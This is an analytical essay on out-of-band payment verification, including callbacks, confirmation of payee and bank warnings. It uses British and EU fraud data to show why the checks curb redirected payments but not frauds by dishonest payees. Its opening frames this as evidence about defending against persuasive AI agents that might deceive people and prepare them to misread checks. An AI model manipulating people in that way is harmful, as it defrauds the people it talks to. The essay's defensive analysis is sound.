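# Out-of-band verification against persuasive AI agents: what payment fraud evidence shows

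## What is out-of-band verification, and what can each check tell a payer?

Out-of-band verification means confirming a request through a channel separate from the one it arrived on and outside the requester's control. A channel is any route a message can take, such as an email account, a phone line, a banking app or a conversation across a counter. Banks and companies have used such checks against payment fraud for years, so there is a record of where they work and fail.

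That record now matters outside banking too. AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, can hold long conversations with people. An obvious defence against a deceptive agent is to check its claims with somebody else, but this may not work if the agent has had weeks to shape what the person checking expects to hear. Nearly all the evidence comes from frauds run by people, so applying it to AI takes an argument as well as data.

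An Australian court case illustrates most of what this section defines. In April 2022, Inoteq owed about A$235,000 to a supplier, Mobius, for electrical work. A fraudster broke into Mobius's email account and used it to tell Inoteq that Mobius's bank details had changed. An Inoteq employee phoned Mobius to check. Mobius said nothing had changed, but the line was bad and the employee could not make out the answer. Instead of calling again, the employee emailed Mobius to ask for proof. The fraudster replied from the hijacked account with a letter on Mobius letterhead, and Inoteq paid. According to *Cyber scammed*, a note on the judgment by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, the bank recovered A$43,541 and the court ordered Inoteq to pay Mobius the rest.

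The phone call was a callback, in which the payer rings a known contact, on a number obtained independently of the request, to confirm the payment details. West Bank (2026), an American bank, tells its business customers to use the number already in their records and to ignore any contact details in the message asking for the change. This matters because whoever wrote a fraudulent message also chose the phone number in it.

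The follow-up email went through the channel the fraudster already controlled, so it was not an out-of-band check. Blackmore (2025), in *Liability for bank payment fraud*, points out that a hacker who receives a query by email can answer it, and will often keep up several rounds of correspondence, whereas a payer who telephones will speak to the real supplier. Scamwatch, the government's scam-reporting service, describes another Australian case in *Business email compromise victim*. The payer compared the sender's address with the supplier's, and the two matched because the fraudsters appear to have had access to the supplier's own account. The supplier never received the payer's replies.

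Both cases are business email compromise, fraud against an organisation through a hijacked or imitated email account. The standard advice against it, such as the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024), includes using a secondary channel to verify any change in account information. Email is a poor secondary channel. The US standards agency, NIST, forbids it for out-of-band authentication in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), partly because a mailbox may be protected only by a password, as Mobius's was.

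When American bank regulators described out-of-band verification in 2011, in the FFIEC's *Supplement to Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment*, they were worried about malware. Criminals had software that could sit between a customer and the bank's website and alter a transfer on its way through. A transaction begun on the internet therefore had to be verified through an independent channel, such as the telephone, before it could complete. The regulators warned that a confirmation sent to the same infected device might be worthless. They were treating the customer as reliable and the computer as compromised, but in many of the frauds that matter now, the devices work properly and the customer has been deceived.

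### What each check can establish

A payer can use a callback to find out whether the supplier sent the request and whether the new account is the supplier's. A callback cannot establish whether the supplier is honest, because the supplier is the one answering.

In confirmation of payee, called verification of payee in the EU, the recipient's bank compares the name the payer enters with the name it holds for that account. Pay.UK, which runs the British service, lists four possible results in its *FAQs*: a match; a close match, in which case the payer sees the real name; no match; and "unavailable", for example when the system times out. A match tells the payer that the account belongs to the name entered, but not that this person should be paid, because a fraudster who gives the account holder's true name will also produce a match. Pay.UK concedes that the service is "not a silver bullet".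 The service also doesn't block payments. Finextra's *UK watchdog preps confirmation of payee service* reported, before the service was introduced, that customers decide whether to go ahead whatever the result.

A bank can check the customer by sending a short-lived, one-time code to their phone or asking for approval inside its app. A response tells the bank that whoever controls the phone is taking part, which is good evidence against a thief who has only a stolen password but poor evidence that the person understands what they are authorising. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that criminals regularly talk customers into reading codes out to them. NIST states that out-of-band authentication is not phishing-resistant. Its *Glossary* defines a phishing-resistant method as one that keeps secrets from an impostor "without reliance on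 the vigilance of the claimant", the person who is logging in. A code that someone can repeat over the phone does not meet this definition, because keeping it secret depends entirely on that person's vigilance.

A bank warning is a message, usually on the payment screen, that describes a known type of fraud and asks the customer to reconsider whether they want to make the payment. Unless a name mismatch triggered it, the warning gives no new information about the payee. The customer has to recognise that the description matches what is happening. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) lists "having regard to relevant warnings" among the things expected of consumers under Britain's rules on refunding fraud victims.

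Bank staff can test a customer's reasons for a payment, which a code or a callback cannot do, but this only works if the customer tells them the real reasons. Under the Banking Protocol, British branches train staff to recognise signs that a criminal is manipulating a customer and to call the police. UK Finance gives an example from April 2025. Two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering and came back to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. A member of staff raised the alarm, and police arrested two men who were waiting outside in a van. A name check would not have helped, because the customers knew whom they were paying. The signs of fraud were a cold call, pushy tradesmen, a large second demand and no contract.

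A payment hold is a delay that a bank or an authority imposes on a suspicious payment. The hold itself establishes nothing about the payee or the customer, but it gives time for other checks. The FFIEC supplement describes monitoring software that stops an unusual transfer so that the bank or the customer can verify or cancel it. If nobody uses that time to check the payment, or the customer spends it talking to the fraudster, the payment may still go out because of the same lie.

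### Redirected payments and dishonest payees

A payer can thus get good information about accounts, senders and devices, but usually still doesn't know whether the story behind the payment is true. How much this matters depends on the kind of fraud.

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal deceives the victim into sending the payment themselves. Frontier Economics' definition covers payments that go to someone the payer did not mean to pay and payments that go towards a purpose the payer did not intend. UK Finance's two main categories, malicious redirection and malicious payees, are nearly the same.

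In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay a genuine party but the money goes to a criminal. UK Finance gives the example of a house buyer who is about to send a deposit to a solicitor when a criminal sends them new account details. The lie is easy to test because it concerns only an account number, and at least two honest parties can contradict it. The solicitor knows which account the firm uses, so a phone call to the solicitor would expose the fraud. The receiving bank knows whose name is on the new account, so a name check might also expose it if the criminal's account is in a different name.

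In a malicious payee scam, the victim pays the person they meant to pay, but that person is the fraudster. For example, someone advertises a car at a low price, persuades the buyer to pay by bank transfer, and disappears. Suppose the buyer runs every available check before paying. The seller answers the phone and confirms the account details, which are correct. The name can match, and the buyer intentionally approves the payment in the banking app. All of these checks give accurate results, but the buyer still never receives a car. UK Finance says of investment scams that people who believe the payee is genuine are likely to pay regardless of warnings.

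Someone honest might still be able to help the car buyer. A friend or a bank employee might find the price suspicious, and for investments there are registers of authorised firms. But none of these people is a party to the payment, so the ordinary checks do not lead to them. The buyer has to find them and ask about the story rather than the account.

A victim may not think to ask an honest party even when one exists. UK Finance counts it as malicious redirection when a criminal phones a victim, poses as their bank and says their savings must move to a "safe account". The real bank is an honest party that could expose the lie at once, but the victim has no reason to call it because they believe they are already speaking to it.

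### Four conditions for stopping a fraud

For a check to stop a fraudulent payment, four things have to be true:

1. Somebody carries the check out.
2. It reaches a source that is honest and independent of the fraudster.
3. The question put to that source is one whose true answer would expose the lie.
4. The payer acts on the answer.

One failure is enough to let a fraudulent payment through, as the Inoteq case shows. The employee called the real supplier, Mobius, and asked about the bank details. That was a good question because it could expose the fraud. Both invoices were genuine, so if the employee had asked only whether Mobius had billed Inoteq for that sum, the honest answer would have been yes. The supplier's answer about the bank details did contradict the fraudster's claim, but it never got through, so Inoteq could not act on it. The judge found it astonishing that nobody rang back.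 Inoteq instead started a second check by email, which failed because it reached only the fraudster.

The supplier could have exposed the problem but did not. Hall & Wilcox report that Mobius's director thought the phone call was routine diligence before a large payment. An honest source will answer the question it hears, but it may not know that anything is wrong, so a payer cannot count on it to volunteer information it wasn't asked for.

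A fraudster can make a check fail in two ways. One is to capture the channel, so that a question meant for an honest source goes to the fraudster or the answer comes back altered. This happened with the hijacked mailboxes at Mobius and in the Scamwatch case, and it also happens when malware on a computer rewrites transfers. The check then lacks the independent source it requires. Because the weakness is in equipment and accounts, better equipment and a truly separate channel can largely fix it.

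The other way is to prepare the person. Preparation is anything a persuader does before a check to shape how the person will carry it out or read its result. It affects the parts of the check that capture does not. A finance clerk with an urgent message from the chief executive may skip the callback. A buyer who has heard a plausible reason for a car's low price will ask the seller for the right account number but never ask whether the car exists. A payer who already has an innocent explanation for a bad result may pay anyway. UK Finance's *Confirmation of Payee* tells customers to "always be wary" if anyone tells them to ignore a "no match" response. It also notes that a business's registered name can differ from its trading name, so a liar can explain a mismatch with a reason that is sometimes true.

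A fraudster coaches a victim by telling them what to say to the bank or which warnings to disregard. UK Finance describes a particularly thorough form of coaching in police impersonation, where the caller recruits the victim into a supposed undercover operation against fraud at the victim's own branch. The victim can still speak to an honest employee at the bank, but now has a reason to suspect that employee and may take each question the employee asks as confirmation.

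Security engineers have long known that their analysis should include the person. Carl Ellison proposed studying "ceremonies", network protocols that include people as nodes. In a passage that appears in *Ceremony Design and Analysis* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he wrote, "What is out-of-band to a protocol is in-band to a ceremony." A phone call is outside the email system, but the same payer uses both, and the fraudster may have been influencing that payer for some time.

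Preparation can also affect the choice of contact, and in that case the two methods overlap. McGrathNicol's *Vendor Risk Management* describes a fraudster who impersonated a major supplier's accounts contact. Before attempting any payment fraud, the fraudster asked the customer's vendor data team to update the supplier's contact details, including its email address. The team made the change, so an employee who later emailed the contact on file to verify a request would have reached the fraudster.

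## How does confirmation of payee work, and what has it been shown to do?

Banks route a transfer by account number, and for years they ignored the name the payer typed. A fraudster could ask a house buyer to pay "Smith & Co Solicitors", give the number of an account in a different name, and receive the money. Confirmation of payee checks the name the payer typed against the name on the account.

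### One check, step by step

A British customer paying someone new enters a name, an account number and a sort code, which identifies the recipient's bank. As the payments industry group P20 explains in *Payee Verification* (2020), the customer's bank sends these details to the recipient's bank, which looks up the account, compares the names and replies within seconds. The customer then sees one of four results: match, close match, no match or unavailable. Someone who typed "Sara Smyth" might get a close match and be asked whether they meant Sarah Smith. After a "no match", the customer does not see the real name, so the house buyer would learn only that the account isn't the solicitor's.

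The customer can then pay anyway, correct the details or ask somebody. The customer's bank can also use the result in its own fraud controls. Some banks responding to the call for views on confirmation of payee (2021) by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator said the check had stopped frauds in combination with other tools, for instance when the customer's profile and the transaction triggered extra warnings.

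Honest payments often produce a mismatch. One reason is trading names. Another, according to the trade publication Vixio, is that many small businesses use the owner's personal account. Pay.UK has agreed minimum matching rules with the industry, but each bank has some discretion in applying them.

The check runs only when a customer sets up a new payee or changes an existing payee's account details. In 2021, customers of the largest banks made about a million checks a day, which Vixio put at roughly 14% of those banks' daily transfers. Vixio called this low usage, but most transfers may have gone to payees the customers had paid before. The timing of the check matters more for fraud than how often it runs, because a victim who accepts a mismatch and saves the payee gets no further name warning on later payments to that account.

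### How fraudsters get past it

In confirmation of payee, the banks check only whether the name the payer enters matches the name on the account. A fraudster can make sure the name matches, or can give the victim a reason to ignore a mismatch.

To get a match, the fraudster needs a mule account and a reason for the victim to type the account holder's name. A caller posing as a bank's fraud team might say that a named colleague will look after the money. The victim enters the colleague's name, which is really the mule's, and the banks correctly report a match. A fraudster could also open an account in a business name similar to a real supplier's.

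A match like this can do more harm than having no check. The Payment Systems Regulator found evidence that fraudsters steered victims to mule accounts that produced a match, to convince them that the transaction was genuine. A match may reassure a victim who doubted the caller, because it comes from their own bank, which they have good reason to trust. But the bank has only confirmed the name on an account and knows nothing about the caller's story.

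Alternatively, the fraudster can explain the mismatch away. For example, banks frequently told the regulator that fraudsters say a "new" or "safe" account has been set up to protect the victim's money and cannot produce a match yet. A victim who hears this before opening the banking app will then see "no match", just as the caller predicted, which makes the lie more believable.

Fraudsters can also avoid the comparison by using an account abroad or at an institution that doesn't offer the check. The customer then sees "unavailable", which the fraudster can explain away more easily than a mismatch because it often has an innocent cause.

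The regulator described these accounts from banks as anecdotal and did not publish a count of how often each method occurred. It asked for comments and received 40 responses from banks, consumer groups, industry bodies and others. According to the regulator's response paper (October 2021), most respondents said this kind of manipulation may partly offset the benefits of the check, and some confirmed that fraudsters were using matches to reassure victims.

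### Coverage in Britain and elsewhere

Britain took more than four years to make the check nearly universal. In August 2019 the regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce it by March 2020. The pandemic delayed the work, and the regulator confirmed widespread use in July 2020. The six groups handled about 90% of payments made through Faster Payments, which handles near-instant transfers, and CHAPS, which handles high-value ones. But the check only works if both banks take part, so customers of a large bank still couldn't check accounts at many smaller firms. In 2021 the regulator estimated that checks were impossible in around 10 to 15% of cases.

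In October 2022 the Payment Systems Regulator ordered the remaining firms to join Confirmation of Payee in two groups. It expected the first group to raise coverage from 92% to 99% of Faster Payments transactions (*Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage*). According to its *Compliance report on Specific Direction 17* (2025), 21 of the 29 firms in that group met their deadline of 31 October 2023, and the rest joined within the next year. The second group, of roughly 250 smaller firms, had a deadline one year later. About 180 met it, and by October 2025 only four had still not joined. The regulator fined Bank of Ireland UK £3.8 million for its delay, according to A&O Shearman's *PSR fines Bank of Ireland (UK) GBP3.8m for delayed implementation*.

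By November 2025, more than 320 organisations offered the check and customers were using it over two million times a day. The Payment Systems Regulator said it covered more than 99% of Faster Payments. The legal duty to offer the check was due to expire on 1 November 2026. In July 2026 the regulator proposed removing the expiry date. It argued in *Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026) that firms might otherwise stop offering the check, which would make it less useful to everyone else.

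Banks in the euro area have had to offer verification of payee since October 2025, under the EU regulation on instant transfers. Banks in other EU countries have until July 2027. Dutch banks were already comparing names with IBANs, the international account numbers used for euro transfers. The Banque de France (2025), the French central bank, expected the service to reduce the risk of a criminal substituting one account number for another. It rightly limited this claim to malicious redirection and did not extend it to dishonest sellers.

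Australia began with a different design. Under PayID, a customer registers an email address or phone number with their bank, which verifies their identity and links those details to their account. A payer enters the email address or phone number, sees the registered name and decides whether it is the one they expected. P20 regarded showing the name as a drawback, and preferred the British approach of confirming a name that the payer has already supplied. But a suspicious payer may find a stranger's name more useful than "no match". The payer has to compare the names, however, so the check offers little protection if a fraudster has already explained why a stranger's name will appear. Australia has since been developing a service similar to Britain's, and the Payment Systems Regulator reported in November 2025 that the roll-out was under way.

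### The effect on mistakes

The check has clearly reduced accidentally misdirected payments, in which the payer mistypes a number or has the wrong details without being deceived. For its 2021 analysis, the Payment Systems Regulator collected quarterly figures from the six banking groups, from the third quarter of 2019 to the end of 2020. It measured misdirected payments as a share of all payments so that growth in transfers would not distort the trend. The share began to fall in early 2020, when the first banks introduced the check, fell further as others joined, and levelled off at the end of the year.

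This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and it had no single starting date because the banks joined at different times. But the timing fits, and it is hard to see why else people would have mistyped fewer account numbers in 2020. The figures may understate the effect, because they include payments to payees whom customers had saved before the check existed.

Later figures are consistent with this. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) reports that the value of misdirected payments fell by 35% in the first full year. Pay.UK reports a 59% reduction in claims for payments to the wrong account since the launch. The regulator quoted that figure in July 2026 without explaining how Pay.UK calculated it. Pay.UK runs the service, so it has an interest in the result, but its figure is plausible given the regulator's own.

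Someone who has mistyped an account number has good reason to act on a mismatch warning, because they want the money to reach the right person. Fraud is a much harder test, because the scammer may have told the victim to expect the warning.

### The effect on fraud

The evaluations of the check's effect on fraud don't separate out cases that involved AI, and they leave out much of APP fraud. The regulator looked at four types that the check might prevent: false invoices and changed payment details, impersonation of a chief executive, impersonation of police or bank staff, and impersonation of other organisations. It tried to exclude types that a name check is unlikely to affect, such as romance and investment scams. The four types accounted for around half of the money lost to APP fraud in 2021.

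These frauds rose throughout 2020, while the banks were introducing the check. The Payment Systems Regulator concluded that the check had probably prevented a larger increase. That may be true, but the trend doesn't prove it, because the pandemic had pushed up APP scams in general and left more people isolated at home, and nobody knows how many frauds there would have been without the check. Some banks saw large increases, while at others the numbers levelled off or fell. The regulator thought differences in the wording of the messages might have played a part.

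Better evidence comes from where the money went. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, the six banking groups' customers sent fewer of these fraudulent payments to firms that offered the check and more to firms that did not. Firms outside the scheme ended up receiving more cases than the six groups, despite having a much smaller share of the market. Fraudsters seem to have moved their accounts to firms that did not compare names, which suggests that the check was an obstacle to them.

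An obstacle that fraudsters can walk around doesn't necessarily reduce fraud, however. This complicates the regulator's most careful evaluation, which it published in October 2022. It estimated how far the check had reduced the relevant frauds, relative to firms that had not introduced it, over four periods that all began in the third quarter of 2020:

| End of period | Change in value | Change in number |
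|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| First quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | No discernible impact | No discernible impact |

Comparing firms with and without the check is better than looking at a simple trend, but the two groups were not independent, because fraudsters could move from one to the other. If 100 frauds target each group and ten of the fraudsters then switch to firms without the check, firms with it receive 18% fewer frauds than the rest (90 against 110), even though the total is still 200. The Payment Systems Regulator listed this migration among the reasons the effect was hard to estimate.

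The effect had also disappeared by the middle of 2022. Four payment firms told the regulator that the benefits were probably diminishing because fraudsters had learned to manipulate customers past the check. The comparison may also have become less meaningful, since more than 40 firms had joined voluntarily and those still outside the scheme may have been unusual. The published figures can't separate these explanations. To estimate the benefit of extending the check, the regulator assumed that it would reduce fraud by 10 to 17%, a range that leaves out the period in which it had found no effect. On that assumption, the extension would prevent fraud worth £6.5 million to £19 million a year, at a cost of around £20 million. The regulator argued that the true benefit was likely to be much larger, partly because near-universal coverage would leave fraudsters with fewer firms outside the scheme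 to use.

This argument is reasonable, and since late 2024 Britain has had the coverage needed to test it. The main figure so far comes from Pay.UK, which reports that losses have fallen by 20 to 40% "for some types of fraud" since the launch. The regulator repeated this figure in 2026. We cannot tell how much of the fall the check caused without knowing which types of fraud these are, or what Pay.UK compared them with. Britain also introduced other measures over the same years, including compulsory refunds for many victims from October 2024, which gave banks a strong reason to stop more fraud themselves.

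Companies that sell name-checking services cite larger figures. One told the regulator that in another European country, where the check covered nearly all payments, fraud and misdirected payments had both fallen by over three quarters. The regulator doesn't name the country or describe the method, and says the figure may overstate what Britain could expect. Form3, a payments technology company, says that a payment is 25 times more likely to be fraudulent if the name doesn't match. Even if this is right, it shows only that a mismatch is a useful warning sign, not how many people heed the warning.

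The euro area might eventually provide a cleaner test, because its banks took on the duty at the same time. The latest joint report on payment fraud by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank ends too early to show the duty's effect, but it does provide a baseline. According to A&O Shearman's *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025), it covers 2022 to 2024 and puts losses at €4.2 billion in 2024, including €2.2 billion from credit transfer fraud. Banco de España's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* notes that frauds in which criminals manipulate the payer were already increasing.

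French losses from manipulation rose by 34% to €516 million in 2025, of which €376 million went by bank transfer, the Banque de France reported in *À l’occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l’Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026). French banks introduced payee verification only in October 2025, after most of the year's fraud had taken place, so the rise doesn't show that verification failed. In the most common type of fraud, a caller pretends to be an adviser from the victim's own bank. British fraudsters posing as bank staff have a ready explanation for a mismatch, and French ones could presumably use the same explanation.

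### What people do with a mismatch

Some customers do stop after a warning. Banks gave the Payment Systems Regulator examples of customers who contacted the payee or the bank and then abandoned a payment that was probably fraudulent. The regulator also cited a review by the Lending Standards Board, which oversaw a voluntary code on refunds. At four firms that had signed the code, the review attributed a quarter of abandoned payments to confirmation of payee warnings. Banks find it hard to say how many of these were frauds, because customers rarely report a scam they avoided.

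In a YouGov survey of just over 2,000 people for Lloyds Bank, about three years after the industry introduced confirmation of payee, 8% admitted to going ahead without any further checks when the details were not an exact match. Only 24% would recognise "no match" as a sign of a possible scam, and fewer than half would check further if the service was unavailable, according to Finextra. An "unavailable" result warranted more caution, because Lloyds' own analysis found that payments involving firms outside the scheme were up to 100 times more likely to be reported later as fraudulent.

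The share during an actual fraud is probably higher than 8%. Survey respondents were describing their own habits, and some will have been reluctant to admit to carelessness. More importantly, they had no fraudster on the phone explaining why the warning didn't matter.

The regulator's data have the opposite bias because they cover only completed frauds, and so omit everyone who saw the warning and stopped. The regulator found a significant number of frauds in which the customer had paid after a "no match", and others in which the customer had paid after a match. The data show that the warning often fails to stop a victim, but not what proportion of people ignore it.

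In October 2021 the Payment Systems Regulator reported that the number and value of frauds that went ahead after a "no match" had continued to fall, and suggested that more customers were relying on the warnings. The regulator also had evidence that fraudsters were switching to mule accounts that produced a match and to banks outside the scheme. Either change would reduce the number of frauds involving a "no match", even if customers were no more careful than before.

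Some payments go ahead because customers are confused. Respondents to the regulator said customers did not always know the difference between "no match", a partial match and "unavailable". They also described "click fatigue", in which people who see too many warning screens stop reading them.

Ignoring a mismatch is usually harmless, which makes the habit hard to break. If Form3's figure is right and, for illustration, one in 10,000 payments with a matching name is fraudulent, then one in 400 payments with a mismatch would be fraudulent. A customer could see mismatches caused by trading names and misspellings for years without encountering a fraud, and would learn that a mismatch means very little.

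Warnings can also put people off safe payments. In the regulator's 2022 consultation, several companies that supply the check described customers who opened accounts with building societies or pension funds but never moved their money in, because their banks warned them that the destination account was outside the scheme. These companies had a commercial interest in persuading more firms to join. In their examples, a "cannot check" warning was enough to stop some people from paying a legitimate pension fund, whereas fraud victims, who had someone offering them an explanation, have sent money even after a "no match" warning.

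Based on the regulator's findings, the consumer group Which? called on firms to test and improve their warnings, and to consider phoning the customer or delaying the payment after a negative result. Vixio reports that the group also argued that banks should use the results to identify risky payments themselves instead of relying on customers to act on them.

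## Which frauds shrank and which grew once the checks were in place?

Evaluations of confirmation of payee leave its effect on fraud uncertain, but losses by type of fraud provide another test. If independent checks work, they should reduce malicious redirection, where an honest party can contradict the fraudster, more than malicious payee fraud, where the account details are correct. Redirection should therefore have shrunk relative to payee fraud as British banks added checks.

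It did. The table gives annual losses in millions of pounds, using UK Finance's totals for each of its eight types of APP fraud.

| Type of fraud | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice and mandate (false or changed payment details) | 68.8 | 56.7 | 41.3 |
| Chief executive impersonation | 4.8 | 12.7 | 5.6 |
| Police or bank impersonation | 90.9 | 137.3 | 55.5 |
| Other impersonation (such as a utility or government department) | 55.8 | 77.5 | 36.9 |
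| Total redirection | 220.3 | 284.2 | 139.3 |
| Purchase | 51.1 | 64.1 | 118.1 |
| Investment | 109.4 | 171.7 | 221.5 |
| Romance | 17.8 | 30.9 | 39.2 |
| Advance fee (such as a fee to release a prize, or a deposit on a holiday rental that does not exist) | 22.2 | 32.1 | 58.4 |
| Total payee fraud | 200.5 | 298.8 | 437.2 |

Redirection's share of APP losses fell from 52% in 2020 to 24% in 2025, and its share of cases fell from 30% to 11%. The mix of successful frauds changed, but total losses were almost the same in 2025 as in 2021.

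UK Finance gives a similar explanation for the split. It says name checks and warnings may help to catch redirected payments early, whereas people who trust the payee tend to go ahead despite warnings. It adds that investment scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect. UK Finance has a reason to stress frauds that start online, because it is campaigning for technology and telecoms companies to share the cost of fraud, but the split itself appears in the loss figures.

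The size of the fall depends on the starting year. Redirection losses fell by 51% from their 2021 peak, but by only 37% from 2020. Chief executive fraud cost slightly more in 2025 than in 2020.

The figures also count only frauds in which somebody lost money. If losses from redirection fraud fall, criminals may be attempting it less often or failing more often, and UK Finance's data don't show which.

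### Did the losses change at the right time?

The yearly totals, again in millions of pounds, fit the explanation less neatly than the endpoints do.

| Year | Redirection | Payee fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 220.3 | 200.5 |
| 2021 | 284.2 | 298.8 |
| 2022 | 240.5 | 244.6 |
| 2023 | 198.1 | 261.5 |
| 2024 | 160.1 | 323.9 |
| 2025 | 139.3 | 437.2 |

The largest banks were comparing names by mid-2020, yet redirection losses rose by 29% in 2021. Payee fraud rose faster, by 49%, so the check may still have been limiting redirection losses, though the 2021 figures alone are not enough to conclude that it was.

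The pandemic probably explains part of the 2021 peak, but UK Finance has no comparable figures from before 2020, so we can't tell what a normal year looked like. The end of the pandemic might account for some of the fall in both categories in 2022. It doesn't explain well why redirection losses fell by another 30% between 2023 and 2025 while payee losses rose by 67%.

Public awareness could have produced a split like this even without any checks. UK Finance thinks police and bank impersonation probably fell because of advertising, such as its Take Five to Stop Fraud campaign, and warnings that taught customers how banks behave. It runs the campaign and offers no measurement of these effects, but the explanation is plausible. Someone who knows that a real bank never asks customers to move money to a "safe account" can recognise the lie during the call, while no equally simple fact exposes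 a fake investment.

Better transaction monitoring is a more serious rival explanation, because banks find some frauds much easier to spot than others. A customer who suddenly sends their savings to a new account stands out. Purchase scams, which cost £671 on average, are harder to spot. One payment firm told Frontier Economics, the consultancy that evaluated Britain's refund rule, that prevention was "almost non-existent" for small, single payments. Alerts for all of them would overwhelm its staff.

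The size of the loss can't fully explain which frauds shrank and which grew. The average investment scam cost almost £15,000 in 2025, compared with £9,200 for police and bank impersonation, yet investment losses still grew. Investment victims made nearly four payments each on average, and romance victims almost ten. Splitting the money this way can make each payment look ordinary, so monitoring might miss these frauds even when the total is large.

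One bank told Frontier Economics that reports of bank impersonation scams had fallen by more than 70% since 2024, when it introduced new rules for detecting payments linked to the scam and an indicator in its app that tells customers whether the bank is really calling them. The indicator is an out-of-band check that reaches victims who would not think to call the bank themselves, while the detection rules are ordinary monitoring. The bank gave a single result for both, so we don't know how much the indicator contributed.

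Police and bank impersonation accounts for more than half of the fall in redirection since 2021. Invoice fraud, where the victim usually has a real supplier to call, fell by only 27% over the same period. The overall fall is weaker evidence for callbacks and name checks than it first appears, because much of it came from a fraud that banks could also fight by educating customers and monitoring their payments.

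### What did the refund rule change?

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund eligible victims of APP fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Many large banks had already been refunding their own customers under a voluntary code. But receiving banks generally paid nothing, so they had less financial reason to look for mule accounts.

The rule can't have started the fall in redirection. The regulator published its final policy in December 2023, and by the end of that year annual losses were already £86m below their peak, about three fifths of the total fall to 2025. The rule also doesn't explain the split by itself, because banks owe the same refund in both categories, whether a criminal posed as the customer's solicitor or sold them a car that didn't exist. It may have widened the split if banks responded by stopping the frauds that were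 easiest to stop.

Refunds might also have increased payee fraud by making customers careless, but too few people seem to expect a refund for this to explain much of the growth. One firm complained to Frontier Economics that people buying expensive trainers from strangers on Facebook Marketplace no longer had any reason to check. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), conducted that August, only 23% of adults had heard of the refund rule. Slightly more, 27%, were confident of getting their money back if they paid a fraudster, so some may have become less careful without knowing the details. About half of the victims who had not received a refund had never tried to get one.

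More people may also now be reporting bad purchases as fraud. For every £100 of confirmed scam losses, banks rejected £16 of claims as ordinary disputes between buyers and sellers. Frontier Economics had no earlier figures to compare this with, so this change in reporting may have inflated recorded purchase scams by an unknown amount. It is unlikely to explain why investment scam losses doubled between 2023 and 2025.

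### Why one source shows a rise and another a fall

UK Finance reports that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025. A Frontier Economics study commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator found that the value of scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the refund rule than in 2023, a reduction of £73m a year.

The figures differ mainly because UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it by when the victim sends the money. Suppose someone pays into a fake fund in March 2024, discovers the fraud in September 2025 and has their claim settled that autumn. UK Finance counts the loss in 2025, even though the payment came before the rule. The payment date is the right one for judging whether the rule prevented scams.

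Investment scams make the difference especially large. Evidence from a claims management company suggests victims may take 18 months on average to report one. These scams contributed £63m of the £92m increase in UK Finance's figures for 2025.

Delayed investment claims explain only part of the rise. Without investment scams, UK Finance's total would still have risen by 9%. When Frontier Economics recounted its own data by the date of the claim, it found a 20% rise from the second half of 2023 to the second half of 2025. UK Finance's figures for similar payments rose by 21% even without investment scams, so the two datasets agree, but claims for other frauds were growing too. This may be partly because scams picked up again during 2025. The number of fraudulent payments averaged 34,700 a month in the rule's first year but reached 44,600 in June 2025, mainly because of purchase scams and advance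 fee scams.

Frontier Economics reached the 21% estimate by modelling monthly losses, using data from firms that handled about 95% of Faster Payments. It compared October 2024 to September 2025 with April to December 2023, and treated the months between as a transition, when banks were preparing for the rule. It also adjusted for a summer peak in fraud. The estimated reduction was £6.1m a month, and ranged from £5.5m to £7.0m when the consultancy changed the length of the transition. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1m sent, so the reduction was not caused by a fall in the amount of money sent.

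The estimate includes only scams that victims reported within six months. This makes recent months comparable with older ones, but it leaves out many of the frauds that victims believe for longest. Frontier Economics suggests that these may have fallen at a similar rate, because banks have at least as much reason to prevent them. But that does not show that banks can prevent them, so the 21% should not be applied to long investment scams without evidence.

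APP losses rose by another 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316m, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Some of these claims will again be for old scams. But with a delay of around 18 months, many of the investment scams in the 2026 figures would date from about when the rule began or later, so the increase is becoming harder to attribute to fraud from before the rule.

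### How much of the fall can anyone attribute to a particular measure?

Frontier Economics had no control group because the refund rule applied across the market at the same time. It decided against comparing Britain with other countries because it judged that fraud and banks' responses to it differ too much between them. That is a good reason not to use another country to estimate the size of the rule's effect, but a country with different refund rules could still help show whether the split between redirection and payee fraud is peculiar to Britain.

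Frontier Economics looked at whether fraud fell most at the firms with the strongest new reason to prevent it. At the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments, the rate fell by between 52% and 94%. At the five with the lowest rates, it fell by at most 23%, and at some it did not fall at all. Firms also said in interviews that the prospect of paying refunds had led them to invest in fraud controls.

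This is reasonable evidence that the rule helped, but it probably overstates the effect, because firms with unusually high fraud in one period tend to have less in the next even if nothing changes. Many of the firms with high rates had also been outside the voluntary refund code, and some may have been catching up on basic controls they needed anyway.

The evaluation can't show what confirmation of payee achieved. The name check was outside its scope, and the largest banks had introduced it about three years before the baseline. Frontier Economics thinks the check had probably already had much of its effect by then. The last group of smaller firms had until the end of October 2024 to offer it. The refund rule and a law giving banks more time to hold suspicious payments both took effect that month. A comparison of fraud before and after October 2024 therefore captures the effects of all three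 measures.

Frontier Economics' figures by type of scam provide a partial check on the split, because they use the date of payment. As expected, losses to impersonation and invoice fraud had fallen since April 2023, while purchase fraud losses were roughly level and advance fee fraud losses had risen. Romance fraud losses were an exception because they also fell, although UK Finance recorded its highest ever romance losses in 2025. The fall may be partly due to late reporting, because romance victims can take a long time to come forward and the figures have no fixed reporting window. Frontier Economics published no trend for investment scams, the largest type, for the same reason.

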